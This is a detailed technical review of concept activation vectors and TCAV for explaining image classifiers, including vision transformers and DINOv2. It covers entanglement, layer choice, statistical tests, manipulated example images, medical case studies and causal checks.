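Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, say a concept vector (CAV) is entangled with a second concept if images of the second concept also score higher on it. They generated a dataset of simple shapes with chosen colours and textures, and trained a small convolutional network on each of three versions of it. When colours and shapes combined freely, the cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" was not positive. When only triangles could be red, it was slightly positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

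In the version where only triangles could be red, the network seemed to rely on red to recognise "striped triangles", a class that does not depend on colour. It classified all 2,374 test images of striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used red. More likely, the "red" vector partly represented "triangle" as well. The example images may have contributed to this, since they followed the rules of the dataset and the red ones therefore presumably showed only triangles.

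Vectors for concepts that exclude each other had negative cosine similarity, so the vector for "red" also meant "not green" and "not blue". This effect was weaker with six colours than with three, and it is probably weaker still in photographs, where the overlaps mostly reflect which concepts appear together. In a network trained on ImageNet, the vector for "sidewalk" was close to the one for "hedge", and many of the example images for "hedge" showed hedges beside a path or road.

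If the latent space adds up the contributions of concepts, the size of the overlap is easy to work out. Suppose 80% of the hammer examples show wood, against 10% of the contrast images. The difference of averages is then

l_c = d_hammer + (0.8 − 0.1) d_wood

where each d is what that concept adds to a latent vector. Matched contrast images remove the second term.

### Projecting one concept out of another

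If the images are already fixed, the user can instead remove the related concept from the vector. Let s be the vector for "stripes" and z the vector for "zebra", both of length 1 and with a cosine of 0.8. In two coordinates, s = (1, 0) and z = (0.8, 0.6). Projecting z out of s gives

r = s − (s · z) z = (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48)

This vector is at right angles to z, has length 0.6, and keeps 36% of the squared length of s. Whether the other 64% was worth keeping depends on why s and z overlap.

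Suppose first that the overlap is genuine, because zebras have stripes. The first coordinate then measures stripes and the second a horse-like body.

| Image | Latent vector | Score with s | Score with r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped shirt | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.36 |
| Zebra | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Plain horse | (0, 0.6) | 0 | −0.29 |

The original vector gave the correct result for all three images. After the projection, the zebra's stripes no longer raise the stripe score, and a horse's body lowers it.

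Now suppose the overlap is an error, because most of the stripes examples were zebras, and z describes only the animal's body. The true direction for stripes is t = (0.6, −0.8), at right angles to z, and the examples produced the mixture s = 0.8z + 0.6t. Here the projection gives r = 0.6t, which points in the true direction for stripes.

The vectors are identical in both cases, so the user can't tell from their cosine which one applies, but can find out by scoring images that show one concept without the other. If plain horses score no higher on s than ordinary contrast images, the user should keep s. If they score high, the projection is justified.

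Even a justified projection makes the concept vector less precise. The sampling error stays about the same size while the vector shrinks to 0.6 of its length, so the relative error grows by two thirds. Making up for this takes about 2.8 times as many example images. The new map can be computed directly from the existing maps for s and z, because dot-product maps are linear in the concept vector: S_i(r) = S_i(s) − 0.8 S_i(z).

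### Similarity that comes from shared contrast images

Two vectors can also look related only because the user subtracted the same contrast images from both, which adds the same sampling error to each. For example, suppose two unrelated concepts each have length 0.3 and ten example images, and share ten contrast images, with a spread of 1.0 in every set. The dot product of the two difference vectors averages tr(Σ₀)/N = 0.1, and the squared length of each averages 0.29, so their cosine is about 0.34.

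Nicolson and colleagues seem to have run into this problem with a network that detects melanoma. The vector for "regular vascular structures" was most similar to the vector for the opposite concept, "irregular vascular structures", with a cosine of 0.11. Its cosine with every other concept was zero or negative. They suspect the contrast images caused this, because both vectors used images that doctors had labelled as lacking such structures. The pattern disappeared when they used random contrast images, but the classifiers for the medical concepts then reached only 50% to 65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They concluded that neither set of vectors could support an explanation.

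Before comparing two concepts, the user should therefore build each concept's vector with a separate set of contrast images. Nicolson and colleagues did this in their other comparisons.

### Different layers, different vectors

A user can compute a vector for "stripes" at any layer, and may expect the results to be versions of the same thing. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a of one layer into those of a later layer. Two concept vectors u and v at these layers have the same effect on the model if, for every image,

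f(a + u) = f(a) + v

Since v is the same for every image, differentiating with respect to a gives f′(a + u) = f′(a), so the slope of f must repeat with every step of u. Nicolson and colleagues prove that only a linear function, or a linear function plus one that is periodic along u, has this property. A network is unlikely to learn a periodic function whose period is the concept vector.

If a unit outputs max(0, x), adding 1 to its input raises the output by 1 when x = 2, by 0.5 when x = −0.5, and not at all when x = −3. No fixed change v in the output matches all three cases. Softmax and layer normalisation are also nonlinear, so the same argument applies to vision transformers. It rules out only perfect agreement between two layers on every image, so they could still agree closely.

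In ResNet-50, vectors for "striped" from different layers agreed better than random vectors but never fully, even after optimisation for agreement. The choice of layer sometimes changed the conclusion. At one late layer, stripes appeared to raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard", but earlier layers did not show this effect. The classifier detected stripes with over 96% accuracy at every layer tested, so accuracy could not be used to decide which layer's result was right.

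Such conflicts occur in a minority of cases. Nicolson and colleagues scored the agreement between layers from 0, for an even split, to 1, when all layers point the same way. With eight layers, a split of six against two scores 0.5. The average score over 96 combinations of concept and class was 0.868, and 13 combinations scored below 0.5.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing concept vectors at several layers. In a vision transformer with twelve blocks, the last four are a reasonable choice, each with its own vector and threshold. The cosine between vectors from different layers is meaningless, and so is the result of applying a vector from block 9 to tokens from block 12. If the maps from different layers disagree, the user should report the layer along with the result, since different layers may represent different aspects of stripes. When Nicolson and colleagues generated images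 to match the "car" vector, early layers produced box-like shapes and later layers produced recognisable parts of cars.

### Dependence on position

Nicolson and colleagues tested how much a concept's position in the frame matters by building separate vectors for stripes on the left and stripes on the right. Each vector gave higher scores to images with stripes on its own side. When they fine-tuned a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on classes such as "striped triangles on the left", its results also differed between the left and right vectors, but much less than ResNet-50's did. They call this evidence preliminary. Because these classes forced the model to keep track of position, a model trained on ordinary photographs may depend on position less.

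In DINOv2, the patch tokens lose much of their positional information with depth. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained linear decoders to recover each token's place in the grid in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. In the twelve-block base model, the decoders were almost perfect up to about block 8, then their accuracy collapsed. By the last blocks, position took up only about two dimensions, roughly one for horizontal and one for vertical.

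That makes position much easier to remove from patch tokens than a related concept is. The user averages the tokens at each grid position over a few hundred varied photographs, finds the two directions in which these averages differ most, and projects both out of the concept vector. This removes only two of 768 dimensions, so most concepts should lose little, but it would damage concepts that involve position, such as "sky", which is nearly always at the top of the image.

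For a vector made from [CLS], a simpler option is to add a mirrored copy of every example and contrast image. Any part of the vector that changes sign when an image is mirrored then cancels out. In the melanoma study, random flips improved the classifiers for dark borders and similar features. However, a hammer in the centre stays there when the image is mirrored, so the user also needs crops that move it around. To test the result, the user can paste the same hammer into nine places on one background and compare the similarity scores.

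### Concepts that form several clusters

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, describe a case in which a single direction fails completely. They point out that a classifier learns to separate its classes, but does not have to separate striped animals from plain ones. In this case, tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A linear classifier can tell the four species apart, but the striped animals and the plain ones both average (0, 0), so the difference vector m₁ − m₀ is zero.

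This exact failure requires all four clusters to lie in one plane. In 384 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate two clusters from two others. The vector is more likely to work well for one kind of stripe and badly for another.

Their remedy is to replace the direction with a region, which they call a concept activation region. They measure how densely the example images surround a latent vector l, compared with the contrast images:

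ρ(l) = (1/n) Σ_k κ(l, l_k) − (1/N) Σ_j κ(l, l′_j), with κ(l, l′) = exp(−γ²‖l − l′‖²)

The kernel κ is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by γ. With γ = 1 and one image per species, the density is 0.48 at the tiger and at the zebra and −0.48 at the lion and at the cow, so all four are now on the correct side. Crabbé and van der Schaar draw the region's boundary by training a support vector machine with the same kind of kernel.

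Regions detected concepts more accurately than CAVs did on handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, especially in the deepest layers. On the 112 bird concepts, their average accuracy in the second-to-last layer was about 93%. None of the models was a vision transformer. Each concept had 200 example images and 200 contrast images, and for digits, accuracy kept rising until the sets reached about that size.

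With ten to thirty images, a region may offer little over a direction. When γ is small, κ is close to 1 − γ²‖l − l′‖². Substituting this into the density, the terms in ‖l‖² cancel, which leaves

ρ(l) ≈ 2γ² l · (m₁ − m₀) + constant

A wide kernel gives the same ranking as the difference of averages. A narrow kernel can follow separate clusters, but it needs example images close to each new image, and ten images can't cover much of a 384-dimensional space.

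A region can still produce a concept map. In place of l_c, the user backpropagates the gradient of ρ at l, which Crabbé and van der Schaar describe as a local concept activation vector. The gradient gives more weight to examples near l, so a tiger and a zebra get different vectors. It shrinks when l is far from every example or in the middle of a cluster. Their first version, which used only the images that define the boundary, had vanishing scores. They solved this by using all the images and tuning γ.

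### One vector per image

It helps to know whether a concept has several clusters before choosing a more complicated method. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) find, for each example image, the vector whose dot products with the patch tokens best reproduce a given outline of the concept. They then group these vectors by similarity.

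Their tests covered six models, including ViT-B/16, and 3,212 outlined objects from COCO. The vectors for "car" fell into groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. In DETR, a transformer-based object detector, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped, as did those for bicycles and motorcycles. A single vector hides this structure, and Mikriukov and colleagues found that training one on as few as 50 to 100 images averages out the smaller groups.

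Some of this spread would appear even if the concept were a single direction. Each vector separates the object only from the background in its own picture, so a cat on a sofa gives a different vector from a cat beside a dog. Mikriukov and colleagues treat this as useful information about context. But if the vectors for "stripes" fall into groups, those groups could reflect different backgrounds rather than different concepts. Outlining the same kind of stripes on several backgrounds would help distinguish these two explanations.

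With ten example images, the user can outline the concept in each, compute a vector for each image and compare the vectors by cosine similarity. If fabrics and animals form two clear groups, the simplest remedy is to use one concept vector per group and take the higher of the two scores as the similarity score. However, splitting ten images into two groups of five raises the typical error of each vector from 0.32 to 0.45. The user also has to set the threshold on the higher score, since an image without stripes can now pass by scoring high on either vector.

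A concept cone is a compromise between one direction and separate clusters. It contains every sum a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ with a₁ and a₂ at least zero, where d₁ and d₂ could be the vectors for fabric and animal stripes. Suppose the two vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and a shirt scores 3 on d₁ and −2 on d₂. Its score on the average direction, scaled to length 1, is (3 − 2)/√2 = 0.71. Its score on the cone is 3, because the negative score counts as zero. An image that scores 3 on both vectors has a cone score of √(9 + 9) = 4.24, compared with 3 if only the higher score counted.

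### What is known about the geometry of DINOv2

The most detailed study of these questions in a DINO model partly supports the idea that single directions represent concepts. Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to approximate each DINOv2 token as a weighted sum of just eight vectors from a learned dictionary of 32,000. These sums explained over 88% of the variation in the tokens, and many of the vectors correspond to recognisable concepts. A single direction can therefore capture a good deal, at least for the concepts the autoencoder picks out.

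Some dictionary vectors, such as those for white and black shirts, point in almost exactly opposite directions. A cosine near −1 can therefore mean that two concepts are opposite ends of one scale rather than unrelated.

Other results fit less well with the idea that concepts are independent directions. If they were, the dictionary vectors should be nearly at right angles, but training made them more alike than random vectors are. Fel and colleagues also found that a straight line between two tokens soon leaves the region where real tokens lie.

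Under one proposal, a token is a sum of several mixtures, for example one that places it among animals, another among colours and a third among textures. Each mixture is a weighted average of a few typical points, or archetypes, with positive weights that sum to 1. A concept is then a bounded region around its archetypes. Under this view, moving a token towards "stripes" makes it more striped only until it reaches the archetype, but its dot product with the "stripes" direction keeps rising if it moves further.

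Part of the argument for fixed archetypes comes from attention. Each head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which always lies between them, and the layer adds the heads' outputs together. This is true of any transformer, but the value vectors change from image to image, so it does not establish that there are fixed archetypes. The MLPs also add their own outputs.

In another test, about ten archetypes per image reconstructed the image's tokens with less error than the sparse autoencoder did. Fel and colleagues fitted the archetypes to each image but used one autoencoder dictionary for all images, which favours the archetypes in this comparison. They describe their evidence as preliminary and compatible with other explanations.

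The two views may rarely give different rankings of ordinary photographs, because real images do not lie far beyond the archetypes. They differ more when a user moves a latent vector a long way along l_c, so small steps are safer.

Fel and colleagues also found concepts that a map would misrepresent no matter how good the vector is. For several ImageNet classes, one of the three most important dictionary vectors was active everywhere except on the object. For example, one was active on the grass around a rabbit, but this activation disappeared when they masked the rabbit. A user could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model relies on grass. Covering the object and recomputing the map would reveal the error.

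Hundreds of other dictionary vectors were active only in the register tokens, and those that Fel and colleagues inspected responded to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur or lighting. A concept map leaves out the register tokens. For a concept like "blurred", a user of a model with registers should compare an image's register tokens with a vector made from the examples' register tokens, and should not expect the result to show where the concept is in the image.

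### Altered example images

The concept vector depends on the example images, so someone who can change those images can change the explanation without touching the model. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) showed this on several models, including a vision transformer. Small changes to the example images made concepts look more or less important to a class. Random noise in the images also affected the results, so poor image quality can distort the explanation by accident.

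The contrast images are another weak point. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) stress in *Concept Activation Vectors* that the vector depends on them just as directly, although users choose them rather arbitrarily. They also showed that deliberately manipulating the vector can shift the measured influence of a concept on a class.

The leave-one-out check can reveal a single altered image, but not a slight change in the same direction to every image. The best protection is to compare the result with one from a second, independent source of example and contrast images. An easier check is to resize or recompress the images and compute the vector again. Finely tuned alterations often don't survive this, but passing the check is only weak evidence that the images are unaltered.

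It also helps to choose the contrast images before seeing any results, repeat the analysis with several random sets of them, and publish all the images with the explanation. Crabbé and van der Schaar report that their regions are robust to adversarial changes. *Adversarial TCAV* (2020) reports that a modified CAV is more robust to changes in the images being explained, but this does not protect against changes to the example images.

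## Testing whether a classifier's decision depends on the concept

A concept map is computed from the similarity score g, which doesn't depend on the classifier. Suppose a latent space has two coordinates, one for stripes and one for a horse-like body, and a photograph of a zebra lies at (2, 3). One classifier computes its "zebra" logit as three times the stripes coordinate, and another as twice the body coordinate. Both logits are 6, and the stripes map is the same for both classifiers because they share the latent space. But adding 0.1 to the stripes coordinate raises the first logit by 0.3 and leaves the second unchanged.

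*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether a network encodes a concept and whether it uses that concept. A linear classifier's accuracy in telling example images from contrast images indicates whether the network encodes the concept. Testing whether the network uses it requires measuring how a class score responds to the concept.

### The TCAV score

Kim and colleagues introduced a test of this response in 2018, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Let a be an image's activations at some layer, f_k(a) the logit for class k that the rest of the network computes from them, and v the CAV at that layer, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is the directional derivative

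D_k(x) = lim_{ε→0} [f_k(a + εv) − f_k(a)]/ε = ∇f_k(a) · v

It measures how fast the logit rises when the activations of image x move a tiny step towards the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this derivative is positive:

TCAV_k = |{x in class k : D_k(x) > 0}| / |{x in class k}|

Suppose the "zebra" logit is f(a) = a₁a₂, so that stripes (a₁) count only on a horse-like body (a₂). The gradient is then (a₂, a₁). The table gives the derivative in five photographs of zebras for two CAVs, which could come from different sets of contrast images.

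| Activations | Gradient | Derivative along (1, 0) | Derivative along (0.98, −0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (3, 2) | 3.0 | 2.54 |
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.76 |
| (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| (2, 0.1) | (0.1, 2) | 0.1 | −0.30 |
| (1, −0.5) | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | −0.69 |
| **TCAV score** | | **0.8** | **0.6** |

The two CAVs are only about 12° apart, but the derivative for the fourth photograph changes sign, so the score drops from 0.8 to 0.6. The score also counts only the sign, so a derivative of 0.1 has the same effect as one of 3.0. Kim and colleagues chose the sign because it makes the score easy to read, and they note that a measure based on the derivative's size is also possible.

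### The significance test

Since even random images produce a CAV, a single score means little. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV again and again, typically 500 times, each time with a new random set of contrast images. A two-sided t-test then compares the resulting scores with 0.5, the value expected if the concept has no consistent effect. With R runs, an average score T and a standard deviation s between runs, the test statistic is

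t = (T − 0.5) / (s/√R)

They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of hypotheses, m. They use m = 2, so a level of 0.05 becomes 0.025.

With 500 runs and s = 0.20, an average score of 0.52 gives t = 2.24 and p ≈ 0.026, which just fails the corrected test. An average of 0.53 gives t = 3.35 and passes easily, although it is hardly different from 0.5, so a significant result is not necessarily an important one. A user who tests 20 concepts at 12 layers needs a much stricter significance level, 0.05/240 or about 0.0002, because 240 tests at a level of 0.05 produce about 12 false positives on average.

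The test has a weakness that more runs can't fix, because every run uses the same example images. Suppose these are thirty unrelated photographs, each run draws 300 contrast images, and the concept vector is the difference between the two averages. The sampling error of the thirty photographs is then the same in every run and typically √(300/30) ≈ 3.2 times as large as the variation between runs, so the derivative usually keeps its sign. If the classifier is linear, this meaningless concept passes the test about 97% of the time.

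A safer test is whether the derivative for the real concept is larger in absolute value than those for 99 random sets of example images, as in the earlier checks of concept vectors and maps.

In 2018, Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two convolutional networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. The concept "red" influenced predictions of fire engines, "stripes" influenced predictions of zebras, and "female" influenced predictions of aprons, which suggests gender bias. At one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the significance test.

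### Why the score can stay unstable

Wenkmann and Garreau found that adding contrast images kept reducing the variance of the CAV, but the variance of the TCAV score often levelled off. They attribute this to borderline images like the fourth photograph in the table, whose derivative is so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV reverses its sign. They recommend dividing the contrast images among several runs and averaging the scores, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

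Schnoor and colleagues recommend the opposite: use all the images for one CAV and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one,

(1/M) Σ_x Φ(D_k(x)/τ(x))

where M is the number of class images, τ(x) is the standard deviation of the derivative caused by sampling error in the CAV, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A derivative of 0.1 with τ = 0.4 then counts as Φ(0.25) = 0.60 instead of 1. Each term estimates the probability that the concept raises the logit for that image. A flatter version of the curve matches the average of the many-run method with roughly a third less variance, provided the errors are normally distributed.

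The disagreement is mostly about the yes-or-no count, for which averaging over runs does help. The gradual count doesn't need this averaging, but it still measures certainty about the sign of the effect rather than its size. Even a tiny derivative counts as 1 if τ is small enough, so the average derivative is worth reporting next to either score.

### The trap with a linear head

Many classifiers built on vision transformers, including the one that Brocki and colleagues trained on DINO, apply a single linear layer to the final [CLS] vector l. If a user computes the CAV in that same space, the derivative is the same for every image:

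f_k(l) = w_k · l + b_k

D_k(x) = ∇f_k(l) · v = w_k · v

Here w_k holds the classifier's weights for class k and b_k is a constant. Either all zebra images have a positive derivative or none do, so the TCAV score can only be 1 or 0. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem and uses it to save computing time by replacing a backward pass for every image with a single dot product.

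Even w_k · v = 0.0001 would give a score of 1 at this layer, so that score is weaker evidence than it looks. An average of 0.9 over many runs means that 90% of the CAVs had a positive dot product with w_k, not that stripes mattered for 90% of the zebras.

The dot product itself is still informative, especially when compared across classes. If w_zebra · v = 0.4 and w_horse · v = 0.6, the TCAV score for zebra is 1 because a step towards stripes raises the zebra logit. But the same step raises the horse logit more, so it makes the classifier less likely to choose zebra over horse.

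To get derivatives that differ between images, the user can compute the CAV from the tokens entering the last block, or from an earlier layer, because the attention, MLP and normalisations that follow are nonlinear. Using [CLS] after the last block but before the final normalisation also works, though only that normalisation then makes the derivatives differ. If the classifier itself has several layers, the derivatives are identical across images only when the CAV is computed after the classifier's last nonlinear step.

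Testing a concept at an earlier layer can change the result. Aslam and colleagues measured agreement between two layers as 1 minus the difference between their TCAV scores. In convolutional networks, the last few layers' agreement with the layer just before the classifier was mostly above 0.75. But in ResNet-50, for stripes and several ImageNet animals, agreement using the difference of averages was 1.00 one layer back, then fell to 0.66, 0.63, 0.35 and 0.24 over the next four layers. With a support vector machine, it fell from 0.95 to 0.44. They did not test a vision transformer, so it is safer to check several layers.

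### TCAV in vision transformers

In a transformer, the activations at a layer consist of one vector per token, so the user has to decide which tokens should move towards the concept. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) computes a derivative for every token and weights it by the attention that the token receives from [CLS]:

D_k(x) = (1/N) Σ_i A_i [∇_i f_k · v]

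Here N is the number of tokens, ∇_i is the gradient with respect to token i, and A_i is the attention weight at that layer, averaged over the heads. The rest of the test is unchanged. Apart from the factor 1/N, which does not affect the sign, the formula is the derivative for adding A_i units of the concept to every token i at once. Without the weights, it would be the derivative for adding the same amount to every token, including patches of sky. The two versions can give different scores, and neither is more correct.

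The experiment used a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, with 120 example images per concept and 120 contrast images from the other concepts. Scores were computed for 200 images per class, using 50 different CAVs at every layer, and tested against 0.5. In the deeper layers, the concept a person would expect, such as stripes for zebras, usually had the highest score.

The "dog sled" class was an exception. In 2018, "Siberian husky" was an important concept for this class in convolutional networks. Its score was lower in the vision transformer, and in one photograph the derivatives around the dogs were strongly negative. The paper suggests that the CAV may be insufficient for the classification or may represent something that accompanies huskies in the example images. It is also possible that husky features count against "dog sled" because "Siberian husky" is a separate ImageNet class.

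The scores differed from those of ordinary TCAV under the same conditions. The experiment doesn't show which scores are right, because nobody knows how much this model relies on huskies.

TCAV can also work without a classifier. Wenkmann and Garreau applied it to CLIP by replacing the logit with the cosine similarity between a photograph and the caption "a photo of a zebra". The derivative then shows whether stripes increase this similarity.

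### Captions written into images

In 2018, before vision transformers existed, Kim and colleagues tested whether TCAV gives the right answer, using photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. They trained four networks, each with a different amount of noise in the captions. With no noise, every cab had the word "cab" at the bottom, while with 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word. A network could therefore learn to recognise the object, the word or both.

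If a network stayed accurate when the captions were removed from the test images, it relied on the object. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns.

Kim and colleagues then asked fifty people to judge the same thing from saliency maps for the networks with 0% and 100% noise. In each of six tasks, people saw four images with their maps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the model. They identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

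This is good evidence against inferring dependence from a heat map, but more limited evidence for TCAV, because the experiment had only three classes and the two candidate concepts were known in advance.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained convolutional networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a misleading signal to one class, such as a hospital's text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to images from other predicted classes switched more than 85% of them to that class. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user suspected them and supplied examples, but it was less effective for the blur. When the signal was unknown, neither TCAV nor the other methods tested could reliably detect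 the problem.

A study with 200 people gave a similar result. Participants saw explanations of a dog breed classifier and rated whether they would recommend using it. No type of explanation helped them notice the misleading signal without a hint. With a hint, there was evidence that TCAV helped, but only for visible signals. TCAV can therefore help people check for a signal they already suspect, but they need another way to identify what to check for.

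### Diabetic retinopathy

Kim and colleagues also tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 to 4. Doctors base the grade on visible signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one.

For level 1, the score was also high for a type of aneurysm that is more typical of level 2. This fitted a known error, in which the model often graded level 1 as level 2. A doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this type of aneurysm less weight at level 1.

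The case is a useful example of finding a possible cause for an error, but it relied on a single expert, and Kim and colleagues didn't report changing the model to see whether the error went away. Adebayo and colleagues' later results suggest that this approach works for signs doctors can already name but would miss a model's reliance on the type of camera unless somebody thought to test for it.

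### Lung scans

Brocki and colleagues also used CDAM on computed tomography scans of lungs. From a public collection of 1,018 scan records, they obtained 854 crops of nodules (small growths), 443 of them benign and 411 malignant. They fine-tuned a DINO vision transformer to tell the two apart, and it reached an accuracy of 0.85 on the test images.

The test set had about 128 crops, so the 95% margin of error is roughly six percentage points. The 0.85 was also the best result from a search over training settings, and may be slightly too high if the test images were used to choose the settings.

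The attention maps almost always highlighted the nodule, whether it was benign or malignant. The CDAM maps showed which parts of the nodule pushed the prediction towards malignant and which towards benign.

A separate model estimated eight biomarkers that radiologists use: subtlety, calcification, sphericity, margin, lobulation, spiculation, texture and diameter. The maps for these mostly made anatomical sense. For margin, the nodule's edge was positive and its body negative, while for diameter the body was positive. For spiculation, the map usually highlighted the spikes at the edge, which are often a sign of malignancy.

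Unlike the concepts discussed so far, which users define with a few example images, the model learned biomarkers such as spiculation by regression from the labels that human annotators had given the nodules. The maps therefore don't show how well a few examples would work on medical scans.

A doctor could conclude from such maps that the biomarker model bases its spiculation estimate on the spikes rather than, for example, the surrounding tissue, which is worth checking before trusting the estimate. But the maps would not show that the malignancy classifier relies on spiculation, because the classifier is a different model with its own latent space. Even if the malignancy map highlights the same spikes, the classifier might be responding to their brightness or to the nodule's size. Brocki and colleagues report no study of whether the maps help doctors, and they name people's use of explanations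 as a topic for future work.

TCAV could use the same data to test whether the malignancy classifier's decision depends on spiculation. Nodules with high spiculation ratings would be the examples, and those with low ratings would be the contrast images. Both sets would go through the classifier. Larger nodules may also have more spikes, so the nodules in the two sets should have similar diameters. Otherwise, a positive derivative might only show that the classifier responds to size.

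### Sensitivity and causation

The directional derivative describes cause and effect only for an infinitely small step inside the network. The claim that stripes cause the classifier to choose "zebra" is broader because it is about what would happen if the stripes in the photograph were different.

The logit's derivative along a concept can disagree with the concept's contribution to the logit, even when the concept vector is perfect. Suppose stripes contribute 4 · min(a₁, 1) to the "zebra" logit, where a₁ is the amount of stripes. A zebra with a₁ = 2 has a derivative of zero, so it counts against the TCAV score, even though removing its stripes would lower the logit by 4. A plain horse with a₁ = 0 has a derivative of 4, although stripes contribute nothing to its logit.

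If v is entangled with other concepts, the derivative may not measure sensitivity to stripes, because a step along v may raise the logit by adding features of the zebra's body.

An intervention changes the concept and measures the result. In latent space, the user can set an image's amount of the concept to the average of the contrast images, m₀:

l′ = l − [(l − m₀) · v] v

With a linear head, this lowers the logit of class k by

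[(l − m₀) · v] (w_k · v)

which, unlike the derivative, differs between images. For example, let a zebra photograph have 4 more units of stripes than the average contrast image, with w_zebra · v = 0.5 and w_horse · v = −0.1. Removing the stripes lowers the "zebra" logit by 2 and raises the "horse" logit by 0.4. If "zebra" was ahead by 5, it is still ahead by 2.6, so stripes support the decision but don't determine it.

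Removal measures the effect of a whole change rather than a tiny step, but it still uses v, so it also removes whatever else v contains. A useful control is to repeat the removal with random directions, scaled so that each changes the latent vector by the same amount. If these removals lower the "zebra" logit just as much, the effect isn't specific to stripes.

Editing the photographs tests the classifier without using v. The test that Adebayo and colleagues used for hospital tags works for any concept that a user can add to a picture. For example, the user paints stripes on 100 photographs of horses that the classifier does not call zebras, then counts how many it now calls zebras. As a control, the user paints dots of the same contrast on copies of the original photographs. If the classifier calls 40 of the horses zebras with stripes and 5 with dots, it responds to stripes and not just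 to paint. The reverse test edits the stripes out of zebra photographs. Both tests need realistic edits, because an unnatural-looking edit may itself change the prediction.

One can also intervene on the parts of the network that carry the concept. In *From Concepts to Components* (2025), Su, Kempe and Ullrich compare each attention head's output with a concept vector by cosine similarity, select the few heads that match best, and multiply their outputs by a chosen number. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, scaling down the selected heads' outputs reduced accuracy on a target class to 0%.

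Their concept, however, was the class itself, and the concept vector was the classifier's own weights for that class. Suppressing the heads that contribute most to a class's logit unsurprisingly lowers accuracy on that class. The experiment would be much more informative with a vector for stripes. If suppressing the "stripes" heads lowered accuracy for zebras and tigers but not for horses and lions, and suppressing the same number of random heads had no such effect, that would be strong evidence that the classifier relies on stripes.
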